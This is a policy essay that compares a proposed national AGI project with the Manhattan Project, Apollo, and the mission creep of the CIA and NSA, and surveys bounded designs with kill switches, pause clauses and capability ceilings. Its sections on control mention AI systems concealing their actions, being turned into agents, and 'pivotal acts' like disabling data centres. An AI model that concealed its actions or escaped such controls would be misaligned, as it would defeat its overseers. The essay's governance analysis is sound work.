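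Herbert York later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically correct. He had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he had no general objection to such weapons. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Even if Sakharov was right, the committee's argument about retaliation did not depend on Soviet restraint.

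### Kennedy's goal

On 25 May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the end of the decade. Six weeks earlier the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin had become the first person in space. NASA's *The Decision to Go to the Moon* explains that Kennedy wanted a feat that the US had a good chance of achieving before the Soviet Union. But his goal did not require the US to be first, and he conceded in the speech that he could not guarantee it would be.

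Engineers could use the goal to decide what they did not need. NASA considered launching a giant rocket called Nova straight to the Moon, or assembling a spacecraft in Earth orbit. In 1962 it chose instead to send two astronauts down in a small lander while the main spacecraft stayed in orbit around the Moon. Lifting the heat shield and the fuel for the trip home back off the Moon would have taken more fuel, so leaving them in orbit saved a lot of weight. One Saturn V rocket could then launch the whole mission.

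John Houbolt, the engineer who campaigned for lunar orbit rendezvous, asked a senior NASA official, "Do we want to go to the moon or not?" The Nova rocket or a space station would have been worth having if the goal had been leadership in space, but neither was needed for a landing by 1969.

NASA did have broader ambitions. Stine lists achieving "preeminence in space" among Apollo's official goals. At a White House meeting in November 1962, NASA's administrator, James Webb, argued that preeminence should be the overall aim. Kennedy replied that the landing was the top priority and that he was "not that interested in space". He wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, so he was impatient with work that did not help.

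Kennedy's goal also required the astronaut's safe return. In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three astronauts, and NASA flew no crews for more than 20 months while it redesigned the spacecraft. The deadline had encouraged haste, but a landing that killed the crew would not have met the goal. A mandate to build AGI could similarly require that people remain able to correct and shut down the system, though that would be much harder to verify than an astronaut's safe return.

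### Why the Moon landings stopped

Apollo's budget began to fall before the first Moon landing. According to Stine, NASA's funding peaked in fiscal year 1966 at $4.5 billion, of which $3 billion went to Apollo. By 1969, Apollo's annual funding had dropped by about a third because most of the equipment already existed.

In September 1969, two months after the first Moon landing, a group led by Vice President Spiro Agnew proposed a space station, a reusable shuttle, a lunar base and a flight to Mars as early as the 1980s. President Nixon turned down most of this. In March 1970 he said that spending on space had to take its place among other national priorities. NASA cancelled three planned landings that year. Nixon approved the shuttle in January 1972, so NASA survived with a smaller programme after the last astronauts left the Moon that December.

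The contest with the Soviet Union continued after the Moon landing. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched the first space station, which an American government with a mandate to stay ahead in space could have treated as a new emergency. Kennedy's goal covered only a Moon landing, so any response to the station needed a separate decision.

Both projects therefore had a task with a defined end, although the rivalry behind it was open-ended. Completing the task did not end the rivalry, but it gave the government an occasion to decide what to do next. Truman extended the work on nuclear weapons, while Nixon cut back the space program.

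The armed forces could use almost any improvement in bombs, but a seventh Moon landing would have added little to American prestige. Truman also had to respond to a Soviet Union that had just caught up, while Nixon faced one that had just lost the race to the Moon. Truman's advisers argued largely in secret, while NASA had to defend its plans in public against demands for other spending. Two cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, but an AGI project would probably resemble the bomb program in all three, because better AI would keep being useful, China is close behind, and much of the work would be classified.

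### How would anyone know that AGI was finished?

Groves expected the type of bomb tested in July 1945 to explode with the force of 4,000 to 6,000 tons of TNT. In the test, the force was more than 20,000 tons, and nobody had to debate whether the bomb had worked. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts this with AGI, which has more than 20 definitions in one compilation. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some prominent commentators called it a kind of AGI, while others saw only a marginal improvement.

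Narayanan and Kapoor think no definition of AGI solves this problem. If AGI means outperforming people at most economically valuable work, nobody can test for it in a laboratory, because the result depends on how businesses use the system and what the law allows it to do. If it means a high score on a set of tests, developers can train for the tests without building something as useful as the score suggests.

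They may go too far in concluding that declaring AGI would have no practical consequences. A legislature could attach consequences to an imperfect test, as it does with the legal driving age. But officials would have to keep defending the test against people who thought it too easy, and a project's director would have a strong reason to agree with those critics if passing the test meant closing the project.

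The uncertainty could also make a race more dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when governments may misjudge each other. She suggests that faster development could therefore improve stability. This works only if governments can recognise when AGI has arrived. Otherwise, the US and China would reach higher levels of capability sooner and still not know whether either had reached AGI.

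AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Narayanan and Kapoor that AI will probably start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years and become far more capable than they think possible. If so, the change would be hard to miss, but it would not provide an end point, because a system that can improve itself has no obvious final version. AGI would then be more like the hydrogen bomb, which designers could always enlarge, than like the first atomic bomb.

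### When does a crash project make sense?

In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) ask when a government could greatly speed up AGI by spending on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Their answer depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how easily people can divide it into parts and work on them at the same time. If the US had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still wouldn't have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what the parts of the problem were. By 1942 scientists had a list of the parts, including separating uranium isotopes and shaping explosives.

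With a list like that, money can pay for backups as well as speed. In December 1942 the Manhattan Project decided to build three large plants that used different methods of making bomb material, because its leaders expected at least one method to fail. All three eventually worked, but if each had had an independent 50% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would have been 87.5%.

Levin and Maas suggest several signs that AGI has reached this stage:

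- Researchers agree on the remaining sub-problems.
- They can estimate how much progress a given amount of computing power or data will bring.
- Progress depends more on equipment than on rare insights.
- Teams can try several approaches at once and get results quickly.
- Companies and governments suddenly start to spend much more.

A government can misjudge whether a field is ready. Levin and Maas mention the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which the Pentagon's research agency spent about $100 million a year from 1983 to 1993 to pursue what they consider AGI, long before the field was ready.

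In 2020 they thought a crash project was probably premature, but several of the signs are now plainly present. They estimated that a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo would cost about $80 billion a year, more than they thought private companies could afford. Microsoft alone planned to spend about that much on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, so the case for a government project can no longer rest on the claim that only a state could afford it.

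Levin and Maas also wanted a research goal about as clear as exploding a bomb or landing on the Moon, but money can speed up a field even without such a goal. A government could therefore see its AGI project make excellent progress every year and still not know how much work remained.

### What the comparison is good for

Defenders of the Manhattan Project comparison can reply that they never meant it as a guide to finishing a project. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* presents it as a way to unite public and private talent around AI infrastructure, and Levin and Maas consider funding and urgency the essential similarities. Few projects are better models of speed. The Manhattan Project had the highest priority in a wartime economy, and Stine reports that congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank cheque in early 1944.

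The Manhattan Project was also kept largely secret from Congress. Groves named only seven members who had been told its general purpose. The project was much less successful at keeping secrets from the Soviet Union. Groves assured Stimson that the Army and the FBI were carefully watching Soviet attempts to learn about the project, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing information from Los Alamos, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Toby Ord that concludes from such breaches that AI developers should not put off safety work on the assumption that they can keep their lead secret.

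Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks that nuclear comparisons are leading AI policy in the wrong direction, though she finds some of them useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model, though the harm from a model would come later, when other people misused it. She wants the government to have time to deal with such threats, which is nearly the opposite of what most people who invoke the Manhattan Project want.

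In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) object to treating AGI as a "wonder weapon" that would give its owner a decisive advantage just by existing. They argue that it will be a general-purpose technology, so a country will benefit most by using it widely. They also warn that a secret military project would make the public distrust AI and could provoke a race with China, which is very good at building power stations and other large projects. They prefer Apollo as a model because it was public and civilian, and led to many other technologies.

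Chessen and Martell's programme would spread AI through the economy, fund safety research, build up national data and energy supplies, and conduct diplomacy with China. Much of this may be sensible, but it lacks the kind of specific goal that allowed Apollo to end. They want the US to lead in a wide range of uses of AI, which is closer to Webb's goal of preeminence than to Kennedy's goal of a Moon landing.

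Ending an AI project could also do more economic damage than ending the Manhattan Project or Apollo. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) repeats a colleague's observation that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A president who wanted to halt AGI development at private companies would have to worry about causing one, even if the project had fulfilled its mandate.

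## Do national security agencies keep to their original missions?

Some of the best-known national security agencies have not kept to their original missions. Congress created the CIA in 1947 mainly to coordinate intelligence, and within a year it had orders to carry out sabotage and propaganda abroad. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected Americans' telephone records in bulk under a law written for FBI investigations. Other, less remembered agencies closed or turned down extra work. Through mission creep, the gradual growth of an organisation's tasks beyond its original purpose, an AGI project that Congress gave a limited task could still end up with an open-ended one.

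### Why missions grow

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that when an agency's official goal is vague, its staff work out their tasks from the situations they face, their earlier experience and what their superiors reward. An intelligence officer can learn very little about their daily tasks from an order to protect national security, so office habits can come to define the agency's work.

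Wilson thought that agency leaders often care more about autonomy than growth, and avoid tasks that would bring them rivals or critics. A U.S. Senate inquiry in the 1970s heard that the CIA had once asked the FBI to do background checks on CIA staff. The FBI's director, J. Edgar Hoover, refused, saying he had too few people.

In *Flawed by Design* (1999), Amy Zegart studied the origins of the CIA, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs of Staff. She found that presidents and existing departments shaped these bodies more than Congress did. Few voters reward a legislator for supervising intelligence, and secrecy makes supervision harder. She also found that an agency's original design is hard to change.

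When the threat behind an agency's original mission fades, officials can redefine the threat, and staff whose jobs depend on it have a reason to agree. The agency's tools can also outlast the mission, because a tool bought for one purpose is cheap to use for another. If a surveillance system costs $100 million to build and $1 million to adapt to each use, the first use must be worth $101 million, but the second need only be worth $1 million.

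### The CIA's "other functions"

In January 1946 President Truman set up the Central Intelligence Group, a small staff meant to combine government departments' intelligence reports into national estimates. His directive also told the group to perform "such other functions and duties related to intelligence" as the president and a board of senior officials might direct. The National Security Act of 1947 turned the group into the CIA and kept almost the same wording. The Rockefeller Commission, which investigated the CIA in 1975, attributed the Act's broad terms to a wish for flexibility as intelligence needs changed.

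Even apart from covert action, the CIA's staff were drifting from their main task of producing joint estimates with other departments. According to the Church Committee, which led the U.S. Senate's inquiry into the intelligence agencies in the 1970s, the departments guarded their information so jealously that joint estimates were very hard to produce, and the staff found it easier to write their own daily summaries. By 1949, less than a tenth of the research office's products served the purpose for which the government had created the agency.

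The idea of covert action came from senior officials outside the CIA, including Defence Secretary James Forrestal and George Kennan of the State Department. Historians have usually attributed its growth to the crises of 1948, such as the communist coup in Czechoslovakia. Sarah-Jane Corke gives Kennan more of the credit in *George Kennan and the Inauguration of Political Warfare*.

In December 1947 the National Security Council ordered the CIA to conduct covert psychological operations. State Department officials had wanted to judge each operation strictly on its merits (U.S. State Department). Six months later a new directive, NSC 10/2, added economic warfare, sabotage and help for foreign resistance groups. The directive required that the government be able to "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" for an operation (U.S. State Department, *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*).

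The council relied on the "other functions" clause for both directives. But the CIA's general counsel had conceded in September 1947 that nothing in the Act's legislative history showed that Congress meant to authorise covert action.

The planners wanted a small force for occasional use. The U.S. Senate committee compared the covert office's size in its first full year with its size three years later:

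| | 1949 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 302 | 2,812, plus 3,142 overseas contract staff |
| Budget | $4.7 million | $82 million |
| Overseas stations | 7 | 47 |

The Korean War accounts for part of this growth. The committee also blamed the instructions from the State and Defense departments, which soon set overall goals instead of specific tasks. Much as Wilson's theory would predict, officers judged themselves and each other by the number and importance of the projects they started, so an officer who decided that a country needed no covert operation got no credit for that decision.

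In early 1951 the CIA's director, Walter Bedell Smith, was concerned that covert action had become the agency's most expensive activity. He asked the National Security Council to rule on its proper "scope and magnitude". That October the council reaffirmed the covert mandate and gave the CIA more authority over guerrilla warfare.

Few people outside the CIA could object. A 1949 law excused its director from accounting for specific payments, and Congress hid the CIA's money in other agencies' budgets. Until 1974, only small congressional subcommittees heard about covert action, and not in full. President Eisenhower began to tighten control in 1954, and a committee of senior officials later amended or rejected some proposals. But this committee and its successors individually considered only 14% of the several thousand projects the CIA undertook after 1961. The others were cheap and low-risk,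 according to the U.S. State Department.

An explicit prohibition did not keep the CIA to its original mission either. The National Security Act of 1947 denied the agency police powers and "internal-security functions". The CIA read this narrowly and investigated American protest groups for foreign influence. It continued under presidential orders even when it found no significant foreign connections. It also cited its director's duty to protect intelligence sources and methods, arguing that demonstrators might threaten its buildings or recruiters.

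In 1976 the U.S. Senate committee concluded that the 1947 Act could reasonably be read to allow espionage but gave no authority for covert action. It blamed the executive for not asking Congress, and Congress for not clarifying the law once covert operations became public.

This was arguably a change of policy rather than mission creep, since the president's own council ordered covert action in response to real Soviet pressure. The clause also gave the government the flexibility it wanted. But Congress as a whole didn't know about the new mission, so it couldn't approve it, limit it or set an end date.

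### The NSA's telephone records

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President Bush authorised the NSA to collect records of Americans' telephone calls in bulk. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The programme ran on the president's authority until May 2006, when the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a provision that let the FBI obtain business records relevant to an investigation.

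The public learned of the programme in June 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), an independent federal agency, then found that Section 215 did not authorise it, for four reasons:

- The records had no connection to a specific FBI investigation when the NSA collected them.
- Nearly everyone's calls could be "relevant" only if that word had no limits.
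- Telephone companies had to supply new records every day, while the law covered records they already held.
- The law let the FBI collect records, not the NSA.

Two of the board's five members disagreed that the programme was illegal and should end.

NSA analysts could start a search of the records only with a number that one of 22 officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. They could then retrieve that number's contacts, the contacts of those contacts, and the contacts one step beyond that. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, a search would reach about a million numbers. The board's proposed limit of two steps would cut that to about 10,000.

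The board could not find a single case involving a threat to the US in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack. Investigators could use the records to rule out an American connection to a foreign plot, which saved them time, but the board did not think this justified collecting the whole country's call records.

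This growth differed from the CIA's. The NSA's purpose was still to find terrorists, but the government had stretched a limited law to cover a programme that already existed. The board saw no evidence of bad faith, and it mentioned "mission creep" only as a danger of holding so much personal data.

Regular reviews did not prevent this. The court had to renew its order about every 90 days, and did so roughly 30 times before the oversight board reported. But the judges heard only from the government, and until August 2013, after the leak, none of them wrote an opinion explaining why Section 215 allowed the programme. The board, which Congress had made an independent agency in 2007, had no members from January 2008 to August 2012.

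The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 ended the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. Under the program that replaced it, telephone companies kept the records, and the NSA could request those linked to specific numbers. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board later reported that the new program cost over $100 million in three years and had recurring errors. The NSA suspended it in early 2019. That August, the director of national intelligence asked Congress to make the legal authority for it permanent.

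### Bodies that closed or stayed small

The Office of Strategic Services (OSS) is a clear case of a powerful secret agency closing when its war ended. It ran American espionage and sabotage in the Second World War. Its research branch drew on foreign newspapers and other sources, according to a Church Committee staff history. Truman dissolved the office in autumn 1945, within weeks of Japan's surrender.

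Parts of the OSS survived, however. The War Department took over the OSS's spies as a temporary unit, which moved to the Central Intelligence Group in 1946 with seven overseas stations. According to a CIA history (1994), the covert office set up in 1948 restored the last of the OSS's wartime powers. The government had therefore rebuilt most of the organisation within three years of closing it.

Some smaller national security bodies shut down permanently. Truman created a Psychological Strategy Board in 1951, and Eisenhower soon abolished it. Kennedy's special group on counter-insurgency lasted from 1962 to 1966. Both mainly coordinated other agencies' work, so closing them eliminated few jobs. The CIA also lost tasks, such as running Radio Free Europe, which was operating openly by 1976.

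It is hard to know how typical the expansions are, because few historians write about agencies that end quietly. Suppose 20 of 100 security bodies outgrow their missions, and people write a book about 90% of those 20 and 10% of the other 80. Readers would find 18 books about expansion and 8 about restraint, and might conclude that most agencies expand. The CIA and NSA cases are also well documented because investigators went looking for abuses.

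### What sunset clauses do

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. Section 215 had one, and Congress twice extended the section during the bulk telephone programme without changing its text. The oversight board did not accept these extensions as approval of the programme, because the public could not have known from the text what the government was doing. The sunset clause was much more useful to reformers after Snowden's leak. Section 215 lapsed on 1 June 2015, and Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next day. In March 2020 Congress let the remaining authority lapse.

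A more important surveillance power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, expired on 12 June 2026. It allowed agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate court order for each target. The government says that over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (Michigan Public, 2026). EPIC, a campaign group, noted in *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026) that this would be its first lapse since 2008, and blamed Republican leaders for refusing votes on reforms.

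Surveillance under Section 702 continued after the law ended. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that court orders issued before the deadline remain valid until they expire. The court reportedly approved a year of surveillance in March, so agencies can continue for nine months past the deadline. A new approval on the last day would have allowed a full year. Two senior senators also asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

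*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that in November the heads of the intelligence agencies and the attorney general asked Congress to restore Section 702. Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that two leading Democrats wanted to do so before the newly elected Congress met. Opponents want a warrant requirement for searches of Americans' messages. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target once the last approval expires. The sunset clause therefore helped the opponents a good deal, because they only had to block a bill rather than pass one.

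### Would an AGI project follow the same pattern?

Barnett and Scher consider a project whose purpose grows. Applying the history of the CIA and the NSA to an AGI project is an inference, because no AGI project exists on which to test it.

A national AGI project would most closely resemble these agencies in having a vague goal. A project told to preserve "U.S. AGI leadership" would have as much freedom to define its tasks as the early covert office had. It would probably also be secret and have a rival that kept advancing. Its tools would be easier to repurpose than a telephone database, since the same model can help repair software or attack it.

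An AGI project would be harder to overlook than the covert office, which began with a few hundred people and a budget that Congress could hide. Legislators would probably notice tens of billions of dollars in spending and several enormous data centres, but they might still not know what the systems were doing. If AI agents replaced much of the staff, fewer careers would depend on new projects, but there would also be fewer people who might object or tell the public.

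Another weakness of a sunset clause is that a trained model can be copied and would still work after the project's legal authority expired, whereas the government can delete telephone records and close overseas stations. Charter limits would also have to bind the officials above the project. The CIA's covert mission came from the National Security Council, so rules that restrained only the agency's own staff would not have prevented it.

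## What would a bounded state AI project look like?

A government can run a large AI project without a mandate to win. Researchers have proposed state projects to make AI trustworthy, build limited tools, protect software and infrastructure, and develop AGI jointly with other countries. These designs generally limit the AI system or the state more than an order to stay ahead would, but few specify when the project would end.

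### A laboratory for trustworthy AI

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that many countries jointly fund. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said she would propose a European AI research council on similar lines, according to The Next Web (2024).

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, sets out a plan for such an institution. The laboratory would study how AI systems work, scale up promising methods, apply them to problems such as climate change, and develop hardware. Programme directors would have wide freedom to fund outside research, and in-house teams would do the work that needed tight security. The member countries would have ultimate control, and two independent expert boards would check that the laboratory kept to its mission. The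 plan would cost €30–35 billion over three years.

The laboratory's mission would be to build general-purpose AI that people can trust. That goal doesn't depend on what rivals do, but researchers can always make a system a little more trustworthy, so the mission would need a threshold, such as a maximum rate of serious errors. The motive is also partly competitive. Petropoulos and colleagues want Europe to catch up economically, and a proposal published by euRobotics for a €100 billion European programme calls AI "a race that we cannot afford to lose". A laboratory founded to compete would find it hard to close while American and Chinese companies were still advancing.

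A scientific project could also build a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it, such as the "Scientist AI" proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Its world model would generate competing theories and give more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. Its inference machine would answer questions by averaging over these theories. For example, if asked whether a drug lowers blood pressure, it would give the probability that it does.

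Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep such a system from acquiring goals. It would have no memory of earlier questions, and it would learn from a fixed dataset, so it could not improve its training score by changing the world. They think a theory with a hidden agenda would usually be less probable than one without, because the agenda makes the theory longer. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely.

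The system could still help choose experiments. Suppose theories A and B are equally likely, and a positive result has a 90% chance under A and a 10% chance under B. A positive result would make A nine times as likely as B, so the experiment is worth doing. If both theories predicted the same result, the experiment wouldn't help choose between them. A Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance was too high.

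A government could give this project a partly checkable target. For example, about 70% of the statements the system rates as 70% likely should turn out to be true. But good predictions would not prove that the system had no goals. Bengio and colleagues also hope the Scientist AI would help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligence is possible and how to build one, so the project might continue after the Scientist AI is built.

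### Tools instead of general agents

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to prevent AGI and superintelligence until people know how to build them safely. He defines AGI by its autonomy, generality and intelligence, and thinks systems with high levels of all three pose the greatest danger. "Tool AI" lacks at least one of these properties, or has them only to a degree that people can control. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, is superb at Go but can do nothing else.

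He would back this up with two limits on computing power. No AI system could use more than 10^27 operations in total or run faster than 10^20 operations a second. By his estimate of the speed of Nvidia's H100 chips, the second limit would allow about 100,000 of them to work as one system. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive, or that they could reliably control it.

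These rules apply to everyone and don't set a task for a state project to complete, but Aguirre also suggests work for such a project. He thinks a Manhattan Project for AGI would hardly speed up AI, because companies are already investing so heavily, and would prompt China to start its own. He would prefer an "Apollo project" for secure and controllable systems, much of it defensive.

### Defensive programmes

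Aguirre's Apollo project would build security features into AI chips and use AI to rewrite existing software so that engineers can prove it is secure. It would also develop formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as a working off-switch. Engineers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he expects AI to make it possible for much larger programs.

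Replacing insecure software suits a bounded mandate. A government could list the programs that run its power grid, replace them with more secure ones, and close the project. The grid would then be harder to attack, regardless of what China did.

Biosecurity is harder to bound. Barnett and Scher doubt that defensive technology can keep up with every threat, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. They think strong controls on the supply of dangerous technology could help, but would need more government involvement. A biosecurity project could complete a particular job, such as building a network that detects a new virus in a city's sewage within a week, but it could not finish protecting the country, because an attacker could always design another virus.

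### An international project

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. Member countries would prohibit anyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of computation. The paper suggests a limit of 10^24 operations.

MAGIC would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people could understand and limit. It would move on to more capable models only after proving these safe. If it failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. MAGIC would need evidence of safety to continue, which is stricter than the plan by Harris and Harris, where leaders may halt a project after evidence of danger. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not name a result that would complete MAGIC's work. They expect it to start with narrow scientific systems and perhaps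 go on to general ones that could automate much of the economy.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research group Forethought, includes a draft treaty in plain English. Forethought bases its plan on Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought prefers Intelsat to the Manhattan Project or CERN because it thinks AGI's main uses will probably be commercial.

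Under the treaty, the US would hold 52% of the shares and eight other founding countries would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Shareholders would vote in proportion to their shares, except for companies, which could buy shares but not vote. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the vote, so the US could not make them alone.

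The US could, however, block any decision, including a decision to stop. The other founders' main protection would be physical. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres, half of which would be outside the US. Where technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide the parts among the founders, so that no country could take a finished system for itself.

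The treaty has a more definite target than the American proposals. It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise, and an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when a system qualified. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the project itself has no such deadline, and Forethought expects it to continue and eventually build superintelligence.

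| Design | Result sought | Type of system | Who verifies | What ends the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN for AI | Trustworthy AI | General-purpose | Member countries and expert boards | No stated result |
| Scientist AI | Reliable explanations and predictions | General, but without goals | Not settled | No stated result; it may lead to work on superintelligence |
| Aguirre's Apollo project | Secure chips and software, and AI for science | Tools | Mathematical proof, for some parts | Each task could end separately |
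| MAGIC | Safe advanced AI | Narrow at first, then perhaps general | The consortium; members check each other's bans | Work stops if it cannot prove safety |
| Forethought's treaty | AGI, then superintelligence | General | An expert committee | Only the interim rules have a deadline |

### One limited system to end the danger

Some AI safety researchers have considered a different kind of bounded project. It would build a single AI system just capable enough to do one task that stops anyone from building a dangerous superintelligence. They often call this task a "pivotal act". It might be disabling the world's largest AI data centres, or inventing a way to monitor them that no government could evade.

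Supporters can call this restraint because the project would stop well short of superintelligence. Barnett and Scher think it might be safer than a race for the same reason. They also ask whether a state could secure its position without violence, for example by demonstrating what its AI can do, credibly promising not to attack, or developing very strong defences.

The objection is that the project would limit the AI system but not the state, which would decide what technology every other country may have. Those countries would have much the same reason to attack this project as one racing to superintelligence, because they could not be sure that it would stop after one task. Nobody knows how capable the system would have to be, either. If the task required something close to superintelligence, the project would lose its main safety advantage.

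The state might also have to repeat the act. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that somebody's AI causes a catastrophe, or about 26% over ten years. A pivotal act with a 10% chance of ending in disaster is clearly better if it removes the danger for good. But if rivals can rebuild their data centres in four years, the total risk over the decade is 25%, almost the same as if the state had done nothing. The state could keep the risk lower by policing other countries permanently, but the project would then be open-ended.

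Consent makes a large difference here. *Taking control* (2023) would also have MAGIC prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally, but under rules that its members had accepted. A state that acted alone would have a bounded objective, but it would be misleading to call this restraint, because the state would not be accepting any limit on its own power.

### A specimen charter

The charter below combines parts of these designs into a small defensive project. No government has proposed it, and the numbers are only examples.

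> Clause 1: Result. The project will use AI to rewrite the 200 listed programs that control the national power grid. It will prove that each new program is free of the listed types of flaw. No official may give the project any other task.

The ban on other tasks is meant to prevent mission creep, and it applies to officials above the project as well as its staff. Congress could still change the task, but only by passing a new law in public.

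> Clause 2: Verification. An inspectorate that answers to the legislature will check every proof on its own computers and hire two independent teams to attack each program. The project succeeds when the inspectorate has certified 190 programs.

A proof rules out only the flaws that someone thought to list, so the attacking teams look for others. If each team has a 60% chance of finding a given unlisted flaw, there is a 16% chance that both will miss it. The target is 190 of the 200 programs because a few old ones may be impossible to rewrite, and a project that had to finish them all might never end.

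> Clause 3: Capability ceiling. The project will not use an AI system that took more than 10^25 operations to train, or one that the inspectorate finds able to automate AI research. The limit on operations will fall by 60% a year.

The limit has to fall because better algorithms get more from the same computing power. Aguirre cites a study of image recognition in which the computing needed for a given performance fell by 60% a year. At that rate, the limit would be 6.4 × 10^23 after three years. If algorithms for the project's own work improved faster, the limit would have to fall faster too.

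The test for whether a model can automate AI research comes from Forethought's treaty, which would let members train models using more than 10^27 operations only under oversight that included this test. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially AI research, while encouraging helpful ones such as forecasting.

> Clause 4: Expiry. The project's authority and funding end when it succeeds or after four years, whichever comes first. It will then delete every copy of the AI systems it has trained. Only a new law can renew the project.

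The country would keep the new software and the proofs, so it would lose little by deleting the AI systems. Inspectors could confirm that the project had wiped its own computers, but they could never be certain that nobody had kept a copy.

> Clause 5: Pausing. The project will stop using an AI system within a day if the system exceeds the ceiling, goes beyond its assigned task or conceals what it has done, or if an outsider steals it. The project may resume only when the inspectorate finds that the project has corrected the cause, regardless of any rival's progress.

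Barnett and Scher want a national project to decide in advance which warning signs matter and who has the authority to respond. Aguirre suggests enforcing such a decision through chips that require fresh permission after every small amount of work, so the inspectorate could stop a system by withholding it. Forethought proposes a broader pause, under a convention in which the US would halt frontier development for a month once AI reached certain capabilities, while governments drafted treaties.

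The specimen charter does well on the four questions. It specifies a result of 190 certified programs, which the inspectorate can verify, though it would be less sure about the ceiling. Success does not depend on any rival, and the project closes afterwards. But the project does much less than supporters of a race want. A secure power grid would be very useful in a conflict with China, but it would not protect the country from a hostile superintelligence that found another way to attack.

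### Objections and replies

A rival may not reciprocate. This matters little for the specimen charter, since the grid is safer either way, but it matters a great deal for any design that requires a country to give up AGI. Aguirre replies that the US and China must each first decide that superintelligence would be uncontrollable and so not worth building. He points out that no army has created cloned soldiers, although cloning them is probably possible. Once both countries had decided against superintelligence, a verifiable agreement could reassure them.

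Hausenloy and colleagues would keep AI chips and chipmaking equipment from countries that refused to join. Forethought would offer a share of the profits to countries that stopped training frontier models, and would cut off AI-related trade with the rest. Such incentives might persuade a country that mainly wanted AI's economic benefits, but they are unlikely to persuade a government that expected superintelligence to give it control of the world.

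Scientific tools also have military uses. Bengio and colleagues concede that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent. An operator would ask it how to build a new weapon, carry out its advice, report what happened and ask again. The system would still only be answering questions, but it and the operator would together be pursuing a goal. Bengio and colleagues would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this. These protections are reasonable against criminals but much weaker against the government that owns the system. A charter for a Scientist AI would therefore have to forbid the state itself from using it this way.

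A project may also need general capability for a narrow job. To rewrite a power grid's software, an AI system has to understand old code, engineering manuals and the habits of the people who wrote them. Aguirre replies that narrow systems can be excellent and small. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a 100,000th as much computing power as GPT-4. Where a job needs broader knowledge, he suggests spending perhaps half of the computing budget on general training and the rest on the speciality. But he admits that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others.

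Bengio and colleagues suggest training narrow systems on the output of a more powerful general one. This could produce safer tools for most users, but somebody would first have to build and guard the general system.

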